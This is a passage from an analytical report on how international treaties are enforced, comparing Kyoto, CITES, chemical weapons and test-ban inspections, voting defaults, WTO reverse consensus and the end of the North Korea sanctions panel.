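| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Country's written reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Hearing, if the country asks for one | Within 4 more weeks | Within 2 more weeks |
| Preliminary finding | Within 4 more weeks | No later than 6 weeks after the country receives notice |
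| Second written reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Longest total, without extensions | 35 weeks | 14 weeks |

A country gains no time by ignoring the preliminary finding, because the branch must then confirm it immediately. The branch can extend the ordinary time limits when a case warrants it.

### Greece in 2008

Greece was the first country that the branch punished, because of how it counted its emissions rather than how much it emitted. In 2007 Greece moved responsibility for preparing its national inventory of emissions from an outside contractor to the environment ministry, and by early 2008 it had given part of that responsibility to another contractor. The review team could not meet the new staff or establish whether the old staff had passed on their knowledge. The inventory was due on 15 April 2007 but arrived on 23 November.

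The UNFCCC Compliance Committee's *Final decision* (2008) sets out the timetable. The Committee received the question on 31 December 2007 and allocated it to the enforcement branch a week later. Greece asked for a hearing, which took place on 4 and 5 March with four outside experts advising the branch. Greece described real progress, but the branch was not convinced the new system would keep working after another change of staff. It adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance on 6 March.

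In April Greece submitted its next inventory on time and argued its case again. The branch replied that one punctual report did not prove that the system worked, and confirmed its finding on 17 April by eight votes to one. Greece had to submit a plan within three months and could not take part in Kyoto's trading mechanisms until it had solved the problem. The whole process took 108 days, compared with 378 days between the attribution report and the suspension in Syria's case.

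Experts then visited Greece to examine the new system. They reported on 17 October that it was fully operational, with trained staff, substitutes for people who left, and a proper archive. Greece asked for its rights back ten days later, and the branch ended the 210-day suspension on 13 November, as the UNFCCC Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) records.

The suspension did Greece little harm because, as ENN's *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* noted, the country had little need to buy units. The government may have cared more that Greece was the first country to receive such a ruling, and it was also well able to make the repairs.

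### Later suspensions

Other countries had similar suspensions. Mondaq's *Three Central and Eastern European Countries Suspended from Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading* reports that Bulgaria lost its trading rights for seven months from June 2010. The dates for Ukraine, Romania and Lithuania come from the Climate Litigation Database, a collection of climate change cases.

| Country | Suspended | Restored | Length |
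|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | Early 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10½ months |
| Ukraine | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |

All five countries had defects in their systems for counting emissions and corrected them within a year. Unlike Greece, the four eastern countries had large surpluses of emission allowances to sell because their industries had shrunk after communism, so suspension could cost them income. Yet Greece, with little at stake, took about as long as Bulgaria and less time than Romania or Lithuania. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difficulty of the repair may have affected its speed more than the size of the penalty did.

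Croatia resisted more because it disputed the size of its allowance. It had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, which would have raised its limit, but the experts rejected the addition. Croatia's plan for regaining its trading rights included withdrawing its disagreement, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*. The process took more than two years.

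### The 1.3-for-1 deduction and Canada's exit

A country that exceeded its emissions target faced a heavier penalty. It had a final chance to buy units until 100 days after the deadline for completing expert reviews of the period's last year. If it was still short, the branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. The country would also have to submit a plan for meeting its next target and would lose the right to sell units.

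The deduction equals the excess plus 30 percent, so a country that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes would have its allowance for the second period reduced by 13 million tonnes. But this assumes that the country will accept a target for that period, and governments negotiate their own targets. A government that expects a deduction can ask for a larger allowance to offset it, or refuse a new target altogether.

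The penalty also had a doubtful legal basis. Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences. Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment, but the parties adopted the rules by an ordinary decision and agreed only to consider an amendment later, which they never adopted.

Canada showed how easily a country could avoid the deduction. It had agreed to cut emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25.3 percent above the 1990 level, according to ENN. The government called the target unachievable. The enforcement branch opened a case against Canada in 2008, but only because its registry for units was late. Canada set up the registry, and the branch dropped the case that June. The branch could not yet act on the much larger problem of Canada's emissions, because the period for measuring them had only just begun.

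By a rough calculation, Canada might have lost more than two fifths of its allowance for the next five years. If its emissions had stayed at the 2005 level throughout 2008–2012 and it had bought no units, the annual excess would have equalled 31.3 percent of its 1990 emissions. Over five years, the excess would have been about 1.6 years' worth of 1990 emissions, and the deduction about 2 years' worth. That deduction would have come out of an allowance of 4.7 years' worth if Canada's target had stayed the same for another five years.

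Canada gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the commitment period ended and well before any finding on whether Canada had met its target was possible. Canada faced no penalty under the treaty. The threatened deduction may have given it a reason to leave, but it had already declined a second target, so there would have been nothing to deduct from.

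The branch eventually dealt with a missed target in the case of Liechtenstein, which had not retired (permanently cancelled) enough units to cover its emissions for the second commitment period, which ended in 2020. The branch confirmed the country's non-compliance in February 2025. According to the UNFCCC Compliance Committee's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025), the branch approved Liechtenstein's plan in June, arranged for the units registry to accept a late transaction "on an exceptional basis", and closed the case in September after the country had retired 1,558,777 units. This was a bookkeeping failure by a willing government, so it is weak evidence of what the branch could have done with Canada.

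Governments did not repeat the experiment in the Paris Agreement of 2015, whose compliance committee cannot impose penalties. C2ES, an American climate think tank, reports that the committee found 208 failures to meet procedural duties in 2025, and that about 59 cases were pending in August 2026. If the pending cases belong to that group, roughly seven in ten ended without the threat of a penalty. Most of the failures concerned late documents, however, and the committee cannot punish a country for missing its emissions target.

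### Trade suspensions under the wildlife convention

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), in force since 1975, bans most commercial trade in the most threatened species. It allows trade in the species on a much longer list, Appendix II, if the exporting country's scientific authority advises that the exports will not harm the species' survival. A poor country may issue permits without doing the research, and the Review of Significant Trade exists to catch such cases.

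Two CITES scientific committees, one for animals and one for plants, look for exports that seem too high and ask the exporting country to justify them. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the country receives recommendations with deadlines, such as to count the animals or set a lower quota. The Standing Committee, a group of governments that runs the convention between its conferences, then considers whether the country has done enough. If it has not, the Committee may recommend that all parties stop trading that species with that country. *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species*, a CITES document for the Committee's 78th meeting, listed 91 combinations of species and country under review, 67 for animals and 24 for plants.

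The Committee's decision is formally a recommendation, but other countries' customs officers can enforce it by refusing the shipments. This works without the exporter's cooperation, an advantage that few penalties in arms treaties share.

In January 2016 the Committee suspended trade in African grey parrots from the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had exceeded its quotas and lacked data on the bird's population. Save the Elephants' *CITES committee deploys trade bans, eyes September meet* reports that trade was also suspended in chameleons from Benin, Cameroon and Ghana, seahorses from Guinea and Senegal, and corals from Fiji. Another 14 countries had 60 days to submit overdue annual reports or face sanctions.

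Penalties for such general failures can be much broader. African Elephant Journal's *CITES conference to strengthen wildlife trade rules for fisheries, timber, exotic pets*, a reprint of a CITES press release, explains that the convention first offers technical help and can then recommend suspending trade in one species or in all the species it covers. According to tralac's *CITES meeting takes bold decisions in fight against illicit wildlife trafficking*, the Committee also recommended suspending trade with three countries that had not met their obligations under national plans against ivory smuggling.

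The count of 66 suspensions in January 2018, which CITES published for the Standing Committee, covers only those in force under the Review of Significant Trade and excludes the broader penalties.

Many trade suspensions last a very long time. An earlier CITES review found suspensions more than 10, and sometimes more than 20, years old. Exporting countries often said they wanted to end them but lacked the money or expertise to do the research. The evidence partly supports this explanation. Of the 24 countries with a suspension older than two years, only four had laws generally thought to meet the convention's requirements, and five had sent no annual report since 2010. In 2018, UNEP-WCMC, the UN's centre for assessing biodiversity, gave the Committee a further review of the old suspensions.

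These figures understate how well suspension works, because a review of old suspensions leaves out every country that complied quickly. Even if a country never complies, a CITES suspension does some good by stopping legal exports that may have been harming the species, though smuggling may continue. Taking away Syria's vote gave people no comparable protection from sarin.

### How the three compare

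| Treaty | What the state could lose | What it was worth | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | International funding, some exports of CFCs | A great deal to poor countries and to Russia, which needed help to convert its industry | Mauritania reported almost at once; Russia ended production about five years late |
| Kyoto Protocol | The right to trade emission units, part of the next allowance | Little to Greece, more to countries with units to sell, nothing to a country that left | Five countries recovered their trading rights within 5 to 11 months; Canada withdrew |
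| CITES | Exports of one species, or of all listed species | Usually little to a national economy, but a lot to some traders | Some suspensions lasted for decades, often because the country lacked money or expertise |

The value of the suspended benefit explains only part of this record, because countries also differ in their ability to comply. A Greek ministry could repair its inventory in a few months, whereas a survey of wild seahorses may cost a poor country more than the exports earn. In such a case a longer suspension adds no useful pressure, and the country can return to compliance only with outside funding. The ozone treaty could both provide and withhold such funding, so it could deal with countries that were unable to comply as well as those that were reluctant to.

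A state that left the Montreal Protocol would have faced the same trade restrictions as one that had never joined. The Kyoto Protocol had no such rule for countries that withdrew, as Canada did, and its trading rights and future allowances were worth something only to a country that stayed.

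## How quickly can independent experts establish a violation?

Illegal CFC-11 escaped into the atmosphere for about six years before scientists published evidence of it, whereas a UN team took 26 days to report that somebody had used sarin on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. These times are hard to compare because establishing a violation involves four tasks. Experts have to get to the site, find out what happened and identify who did it. A political body then has to declare that the act broke the treaty. Treaties set deadlines for getting access and reporting the facts, but usually none for identifying who was responsible or declaring a violation.

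The International Peace Institute (2017), a think tank, explains that inspectors sent under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention investigate whether a member state used chemical weapons. Inspectors sent under Article X, which provides help for the victims of an attack, need not identify anyone as responsible.

Governments decide whether to declare a violation. Trapp cites the legal scholar Thilo Marauhn, who argues that inspectors must connect their facts to the specific accusation without prejudging the Executive Council's decision. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Council to review the inspectors' final report "as soon as it is presented" but sets no deadline for a decision.

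### The deadlines on paper

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable for a challenge inspection. The inspectors can reach the border 12 hours after the state learns where they want to go. The state must then take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours. If the two sides disagree about where the edge is, they have another 72 hours to reach agreement. After that, the state's version applies, but it must still enclose the whole area the inspectors asked for. The state must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival at the border.

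A violator could use these four and a half days to clean up. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival at the border, the state therefore has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors take over when they reach it. They may search departing lorries but not people or private cars, so somebody could still carry out documents or a small sample.

Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours to inspect, unless the state agrees to more. It must send the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The inspected state gets a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the final version is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection. If every stage takes as long as the rules permit and the team arrives 12 hours after the notice, the final report comes about 39 days after the state first hears of the inspection.

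*Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the Convention's separate rules for investigating an alleged chemical attack. If the investigation team has not left within 24 hours of a request, the director-general must explain why. The final report is due 30 days after the team returns, but the investigation itself has no time limit. If an area is too dangerous to enter, the team may have to wait until it is safe, so in a war the 30 days may not start for months.

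The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives inspectors longer, because they may have to search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an underground explosion. Inspectors have only practised, because the treaty is not in force. Several states that must ratify it first have not done so. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, sets out the phases in *Overview of an On-Site Inspection*. The Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on a request, and the team must reach the border within six days of the request. The search can begin after three more days of briefings, travel and setting up.

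For the first 25 days after the Council's approval, the inspectors may use only a limited set of techniques. They then report their progress, and the search continues with more techniques unless the Council stops it. The search can last until 60 days after approval, or 130 if the Council extends it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs separate approval.

The early deadlines are tight because the evidence disappears. CTBTO's *On-site inspection* explains that the aftershocks of an explosion become rarer every day and that some of the telltale radioactive elements decay quickly. Xenon-133, a gas that nuclear explosions produce, has a half-life of a little over five days. About 30 percent is left after nine days, and less than 4 percent after 25. Inspectors could therefore lose some of their best evidence if a request were delayed by a month.

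### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No challenge inspection has ever taken place, so it is not known how well the chemical weapons deadlines would work. By July 2025, 28 years after the Convention came into force, no member had requested one, or a formal investigation of alleged use, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No later request is known. The inspectors cannot start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded the Council in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025), so the procedure depends on one government being willing to accuse another.

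Some governments fear the political damage of an open accusation, as Trapp and Tang suspected. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds two reasons not to request an inspection. A request has to include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The accused state may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. By then the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested an inspection.

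The procedure may also have become harder to use because nobody has used it. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that expectations of the first inspection rise every year. If that inspection ended without a clear answer, the procedure could lose its power to deter. That risk is considerable, because Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as obvious as filled munitions. He expected a pattern of discrepancies that experts might consider damning but the accused state's friends could dismiss.

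In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) asks why the United States did not request such an inspection in 2018. On 7 April a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in the Syrian town of Douma, killing about 43 people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later. OPCW inspectors arrived in Damascus the same day but did not reach the site until 21 April.

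Governments also had less confrontational ways to get an expert opinion. Over the past decade, OPCW teams have worked on suspected chemical incidents in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom as well as Syria. When the country where an attack took place invites the experts, nobody has to force a suspected government to admit them. This explains much of the disuse of compulsory inspections. But invitations do not help with a secret factory, because the government that would have to invite the inspectors is the one hiding it.

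### How long real investigations took

The Ghouta investigation was quick partly because the team was already in Syria. In March 2013 the UN Secretary-General had announced a mission to investigate earlier allegations of chemical attacks there. The UN and the Syrian government then argued about the team's access, and it did not reach Damascus until 18 August, 150 days after the announcement and three days before the Ghouta attack.

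On 26 August snipers fired at the inspectors' convoy, but the inspectors reached one of the affected suburbs later that day, where they interviewed survivors and took blood and soil samples. On 16 September the Secretary-General sent the United Nations' *Report on the Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons in the Ghouta Area* (2013) to the Security Council and the General Assembly. In his covering note he expressed shock at the conclusion that somebody had used chemical weapons "on a relatively large scale". The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible.

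Inspectors investigating the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun of 4 April 2017 never reached the town. OPCW staff attended autopsies of victims in Turkey, and on 19 April, 15 days after the attack, the director-general announced that laboratory tests indicated sarin or a similar substance. The Fact-Finding Mission confirmed sarin on 29 June, 86 days after the attack. The Joint Investigative Mechanism took another 119 days to attribute the attack to Syria. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase on 7 April, before any of these findings.

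The table compares these times with the promised deadlines. The deadlines run from a request, a notice or the team's arrival, but most of the achieved times run from the violation itself, so the comparison is a little unfair to the experts. For Iran, the time runs from the exposure of its enrichment plant in August 2002 to the Board's finding in September 2005.

| Task | Deadline on paper | Time achieved |
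|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Chemical weapons: inside the site within 108 hours of reaching the border. Nuclear tests: at the border within 6 days of the request | Ghouta: 5 days. Douma: 14 days |
| Establishing what happened | Chemical weapons: final report about 39 days after notice. Nuclear tests: progress report about 29 days after the request, search over by day 64, or day 134 if extended | Ghouta: 26 days. Khan Shaykhun: 86 days. Douma: 328 days. CFC-11: about 6 years |
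| Attribution | None | Khan Shaykhun: 205 days. Ltamenah: 1,105 days |
| Declaring a breach | None | Iran: about 37 months |

Only the Ghouta report came within the 39 days that the Convention allows for a challenge inspection. In the Iranian case, inspectors had established the main facts by late 2003, but the Board held back for the sake of negotiations, so the long interval is a poor measure of how quickly the inspectors worked.

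### The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and the Council may then start an investigation.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and asked the Soviet government to explain, but could not send anyone to investigate. After Soviet doctors presented their account in the United States in the late 1980s, some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, considered the meat explanation plausible.

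In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team was able to visit that year, and in 1994 it published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The evidence was fairly simple (addresses, dates and weather records), and inspectors with access could probably have collected it within weeks. Without access, it took 15 years to obtain and publish, and the change of government helped more than the treaty did.

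Russia made the first complaint under Article VI in October 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. A formal consultative meeting of the parties in August and September had ended without agreement. A UN disarmament official told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme, and that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. On 2 November the Council voted on Russia's proposal for a commission of inquiry. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

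Most governments evidently did not believe the accusation. But a standing body of inspectors could have examined it, and a credible negative finding would have been useful to Ukraine and the United States. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) draws a related lesson from the chemical and biological treaties, which is that formal consultations give the accuser a very public stage, and governments can misuse it if they don't agree on what the consultations are for.

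The UN Secretary-General can also investigate suspected chemical or biological attacks. The General Assembly gave him this authority in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. The Ghouta mission used this mechanism. It relies on laboratories and experts that governments nominate, and the experts have to leave their usual jobs when he calls. The mechanism covers only the alleged use of weapons, so he could not use it to search a laboratory for a secret stockpile.

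### What makes experts fast

Much of the delay happens before scientists handle any samples. The OPCW reported that, by the end of May 2025, 20 of the 193 members had given it no usable information about visas for inspectors, and another 29 issued visas valid for a year or less instead of the required two years. Fifty-one had not named the border crossing or airport where a team should arrive. Only 94 had provided a flight clearance for unscheduled aircraft or told the OPCW how to get one quickly. The Convention requires members to settle all of this in advance, and obtaining a missing visa could easily use up the 12 hours that the rules allow between notice and arrival.

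Transport can be just as difficult. At a 2002 workshop that Tucker organised, experts worked through a fictional inspection of a large chemical complex. The OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the airlines had only ten free seats per flight and no charter aircraft was available. Earlier trial inspections had used teams of about ten people, so these problems had not come up.

Honest declarations save time. If the state has already declared the site and both sides accept its boundary, most of the argument about the perimeter is avoided. For most kinds of declared site, the state must bring inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of at most three hours. Access therefore takes at most 27 hours, a quarter of the 108 hours allowed for an undeclared site. A false declaration causes delays. The OPCW spent more than 11 years trying to resolve the gaps and inconsistencies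 in Syria's declaration, according to OPCW (2026).

Standing teams can start without waiting for governments to agree on a mandate, or for staff and money. The attribution team for Syria had to be built from nothing and began work a year after the Conference gave it its powers. But standing teams also lose skills when staff have to leave. OPCW inspectors may normally serve for no more than seven years, which the organisation says makes it hard to keep enough specialists. In 2024 the Conference allowed it to rehire former inspectors, which has brought noticeable benefits.

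Agreeing on methods in advance prevents arguments later. The OPCW regularly tests outside laboratories and keeps a list of those that pass, so the accused state has had a chance to object to the standards before any particular sample arrives. It also has a mobile laboratory for use on site, and its inspectors practise taking samples and recording the chain of custody in places with live chemical agents. These preparations help explain why the first Khan Shaykhun results took only 15 days.

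### What speed costs

Haste can harm innocent states, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose governments request inspections of 100 states, 20 of which are guilty, and inspectors catch 18 of the guilty states whether they work quickly or slowly. If they hurry and wrongly accuse one in ten of the 80 innocent states, eight of their 26 accusations are false, or almost a third. If they take longer and wrongly accuse only one in 40, two of their 20 accusations are false, or a tenth. A quick preliminary finding may therefore be good enough for an interim measure that governments can easily lift, but a poor basis for a lasting penalty.

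However, more time does not always bring stronger proof. The Ghouta mission considered its evidence clear and convincing after 26 days, while the attribution team claimed only reasonable grounds after three years. The Ghouta mission had an easier question to answer, because blood and soil samples can show that sarin was present, but linking it to an air force unit also requires flight records, munition fragments and witnesses.

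Confidentiality limits what inspectors can learn in 84 hours. Under the Convention's rules on managed access, a state may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. It must try to show by other means that anything it has hidden is innocent. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. But those officials were trying to make the inspections work, and a guilty government would use the same rules to waste time.

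One of these protections could let a state hide a weapon, because the state may ask inspectors to test samples only for chemicals on the Convention's lists and their breakdown products. Bertha notes that the Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England in 2018, were not listed until June 2020, although the Convention's general definition of a chemical weapon already covered them. A restricted test before then could have missed them.

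The accused state also needs time to answer. In a challenge inspection, it may have only ten days between the draft report and the final one, and its formal right then is to point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. It can still give the Council its own assessment of the final report and take part in the review. Under the nuclear test-ban rules, the inspectors and the state have 24 hours to go through the preliminary findings. The state may add comments and must countersign the document, but its signature shows only that it has read the findings.

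The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch gave Greece far more opportunity to respond, with a hearing and two rounds of written argument, and still reached a final decision in 108 days. Its task was easier than that of the investigators in Syria, since the facts were in official files and Greece cooperated. But each reply had a deadline, so Greece could defend itself at length without being able to delay the decision.

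## Who decides after the experts report, and can the decision be blocked?

Once the experts have reported, a group of governments usually has to decide what to do about their findings. These governments often disagree, so it matters a great deal what happens if they reach no decision. Under most treaties nothing happens, so an accused state needs only enough supporters to prevent agreement. Under a few treaties, the inspection or penalty goes ahead unless governments vote to stop it, so the accused state's supporters have to win that vote.

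| Rule | Who triggers it | Who decides | Default without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (world trade rulings before 1995) | The state that wants the ruling adopted | All members, any of which can block it | The ruling has no effect |
| Two-thirds majority (OPCW) | A member that proposes a decision | 28 of the Council's 41 members, or two thirds of the votes cast in the Conference | No request to the state, no suspension |
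| Security Council veto | A Council member that proposes a resolution | Nine of 15 members, with no permanent member against | No new sanctions; mandates with an end date lapse |
| Reverse consensus (world trade rulings since 1995) | The complaining state | All members, which must all agree to reject the ruling | The ruling takes effect |
| Snapback (Iran) | One participant in the 2015 deal | Nine of 15 members, with no permanent member against, to keep sanctions lifted | The old sanctions return after 30 days |

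How abstentions are counted can matter as much as the size of the majority required. Abstentions did not count when the OPCW's Conference suspended Syria's rights. In the OPCW's Council, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of all members, so abstaining to avoid offending anyone has the same effect as voting no. One proposal for AI training would create a council with only two members. Either member could cause a deadlock alone, so every dispute between them would be settled by whatever default applies when the council cannot agree.

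### Voting to start an inspection and voting to stop one

The nuclear test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both let a member demand an inspection of a suspected site. The test-ban treaty requires a vote to approve the inspection, while under the Chemical Weapons Convention it goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. The test-ban treaty provides for a 51-member Executive Council, and at least 30 members must vote for the inspection within 96 hours of the request. Otherwise preparations stop and the request lapses, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996).

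Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members must vote against an inspection to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote, so if both have seats on the Council, the accused state's supporters need 31 of the remaining 39 votes.

The IAEA Board's vote on Iran in June 2025 illustrates how far apart the two rules are. Of the Board's 35 members, 19 voted for the finding of non-compliance, 3 voted against, and the rest abstained or did not vote. If the test-ban Council split in the same proportions over an inspection, about 28 members would vote for it, two short of the 30 needed to approve it. If the OPCW's Council split the same way, the inspection would go ahead, because only three or four members would vote to stop it and 31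 are needed.

Under the test-ban treaty, a suspected state can block an inspection before it starts if 22 members withhold their support. Once the inspectors have started work and submitted a progress report, the search continues unless a majority of all members (26) votes within 72 hours to end it.

The distribution of seats matters because the threshold at the start is so high. North America and Western Europe have ten seats, Latin America and the Caribbean nine, and Eastern Europe seven. Even if all 26 agreed, they would need four more votes from Africa, Asia or the Middle East. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported during the talks that negotiators had made little progress on the Council's composition. According to FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty, some states also objected to basing a request on data from "national technical means", such as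 a government's own satellites. The United States and several others insisted on allowing it, and the treaty does so if the government gathered the data in line with international law.

The test-ban treaty's stricter rule is defensible, because its inspections can cover far more ground than a challenge inspection and last for months instead of days. The OPCW's Council can also deal with abuse afterwards by considering whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. For a secret weapons programme, though, the chemical weapons rule seems better, because blocking an inspection may let the violator finish the programme, while a needless inspection causes a few days of disruption.

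But somebody still has to request an inspection. Greengarden argues that the American-led coalition should have asked for a challenge inspection in Syria in 2018 instead of bombing suspected sites. Syria's allies could hardly have stopped it. Two years later, only three Council members voted against the 90-day request.

### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) applies a similar default to rulings and penalties. Under the earlier trade rules, a losing country could block a ruling by objecting. Now it has to persuade all the other members, including its adversary in the case, to reject the ruling, according to the WTO's *A unique contribution*.

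Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a losing country cannot block a case on its own. The accused country can refuse the complaining country's first request for a panel (usually three independent experts), but at the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless all members oppose it. Members then adopt the panel's report within 60 days of its circulation, unless one side appeals or all members oppose adoption. They adopt an appeal report within 30 days unless all members oppose it.

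The loser then gets a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it misses the deadline and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask to suspend trade concessions, for instance by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The members must grant the request unless they all agree to refuse it. The suspension must equal the harm to the winner, and an arbitrator can check the amount. This standard is weaker than the one Downs and colleagues thought deterrence required, since the loser may have gained more from its violation than the winner lost.

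Under reverse consensus, the two sides can still settle if both want to. China and Türkiye, which are negotiating over Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles, have repeatedly asked the other members to delay a panel report from July 2026. In November the members agreed to wait until 17 December, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

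### How blocked appointments disabled the appeals body

Reverse consensus covers only certain decisions. Others need an ordinary consensus, including appointments to the Appellate Body, the seven-member panel of judges that hears appeals on points of law. The United States blocked new appointments by refusing to agree to them as the judges' four-year terms ran out. Each case needs three judges, and fewer than three remained in December 2019, so the body could no longer hear new appeals. The last judge's term expired in 2020, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

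WTO members cannot consider a panel's report until any appeal is complete. A losing country can therefore keep a ruling from ever taking effect by appealing to a body with no judges. Trade officials call this an "appeal into the void". Without that rule, countries would only have lost the right to appeal. IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* notes that losing countries have generally appealed rather than let panel rulings stand.

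In September 2020, for example, a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States appealed to the non-functional Appellate Body and kept the tariffs, even after a change of president, as Do Hyun-jung recounted in the Korean newspaper Herald Business. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time, keeping it empty, and also appealed to it over a panel ruling on American clean-energy tax credits.

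The United States says the judges exceeded their powers. The Japanese economy ministry, METI, lists five American complaints, including that the judges missed deadlines, went on hearing cases after their terms had ended, and claimed that their reports were precedents. The deadline complaint has a firm basis in the rules, which limit appeals to 90 days. But the refusal to appoint judges has also benefited the United States, which can now avoid the consequences of losing a case.

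The WTO's Appellate Body still had no judges in late 2026. On 24 November, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start selecting them, and the United States again refused. In Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the WTO's legal director said 25 cases had been appealed to the empty body, though other counts are higher. Members have discussed making panel reports final, which would end such appeals, but that change would itself need a consensus.

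The rest of the system still works to some extent. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO press release from March 2026, reports that over two years members adopted five panel reports without appeal and settled eight disputes themselves. Sixty-one members, not including the United States, have joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear their appeals. The arbitrators have resolved two appeals so far. Adopting a ruling does not guarantee compliance. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) found eight rulings on the agenda for October 2026 that the losing members had still not carried out.

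Panels have survived because either side can ask the WTO's director-general to choose the experts if the two sides cannot agree on them within 20 days. The rules have no such fallback for the Appellate Body. If the director-general could have filled vacancies after a fixed time, one country could not have emptied it. A government could also deprive the Appellate Body's judges of funds, even if every seat were filled, because their expenses come from the WTO's general budget, which members in practice approve by consensus.

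On 24 November, Brazil asked for a WTO panel on new American tariffs. The United States objected, which the rules allow it to do once. If Brazil asks again, the United States cannot stop the panel on its own. But if the panel rules against the tariffs, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

### The end of the North Korea panel

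Russia exploited a similar weakness in the UN sanctions on North Korea. In 2009 the Security Council created a Panel of Experts to investigate breaches. By 2024 the panel had eight members, including one from Russia and one from China. It could not punish anybody, but it traced ships, front companies and weapons parts, and its regular reports gave governments a common account of how North Korea evaded the sanctions. Each mandate lasted about a year, so the Council had to vote repeatedly to renew it.

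On 28 March 2024, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew the mandate. China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution, so the panel closed at the end of April. Russia wanted the Council to set an expiry date for the sanctions themselves, and argued that the panel had lost its objectivity. Western governments replied that Russia was protecting its own arms purchases, because the panel had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying weapons for the war in Ukraine.

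The sanctions remained in force because they have no end date. Removing them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel's mandate had to be renewed regularly, so a veto could end it. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint body that investigated chemical attacks in Syria, which was vulnerable for the same reason. Because a veto preserves whatever happens by default, the people who draft a mandate partly decide whom a veto will favour when they choose whether to include an end date.

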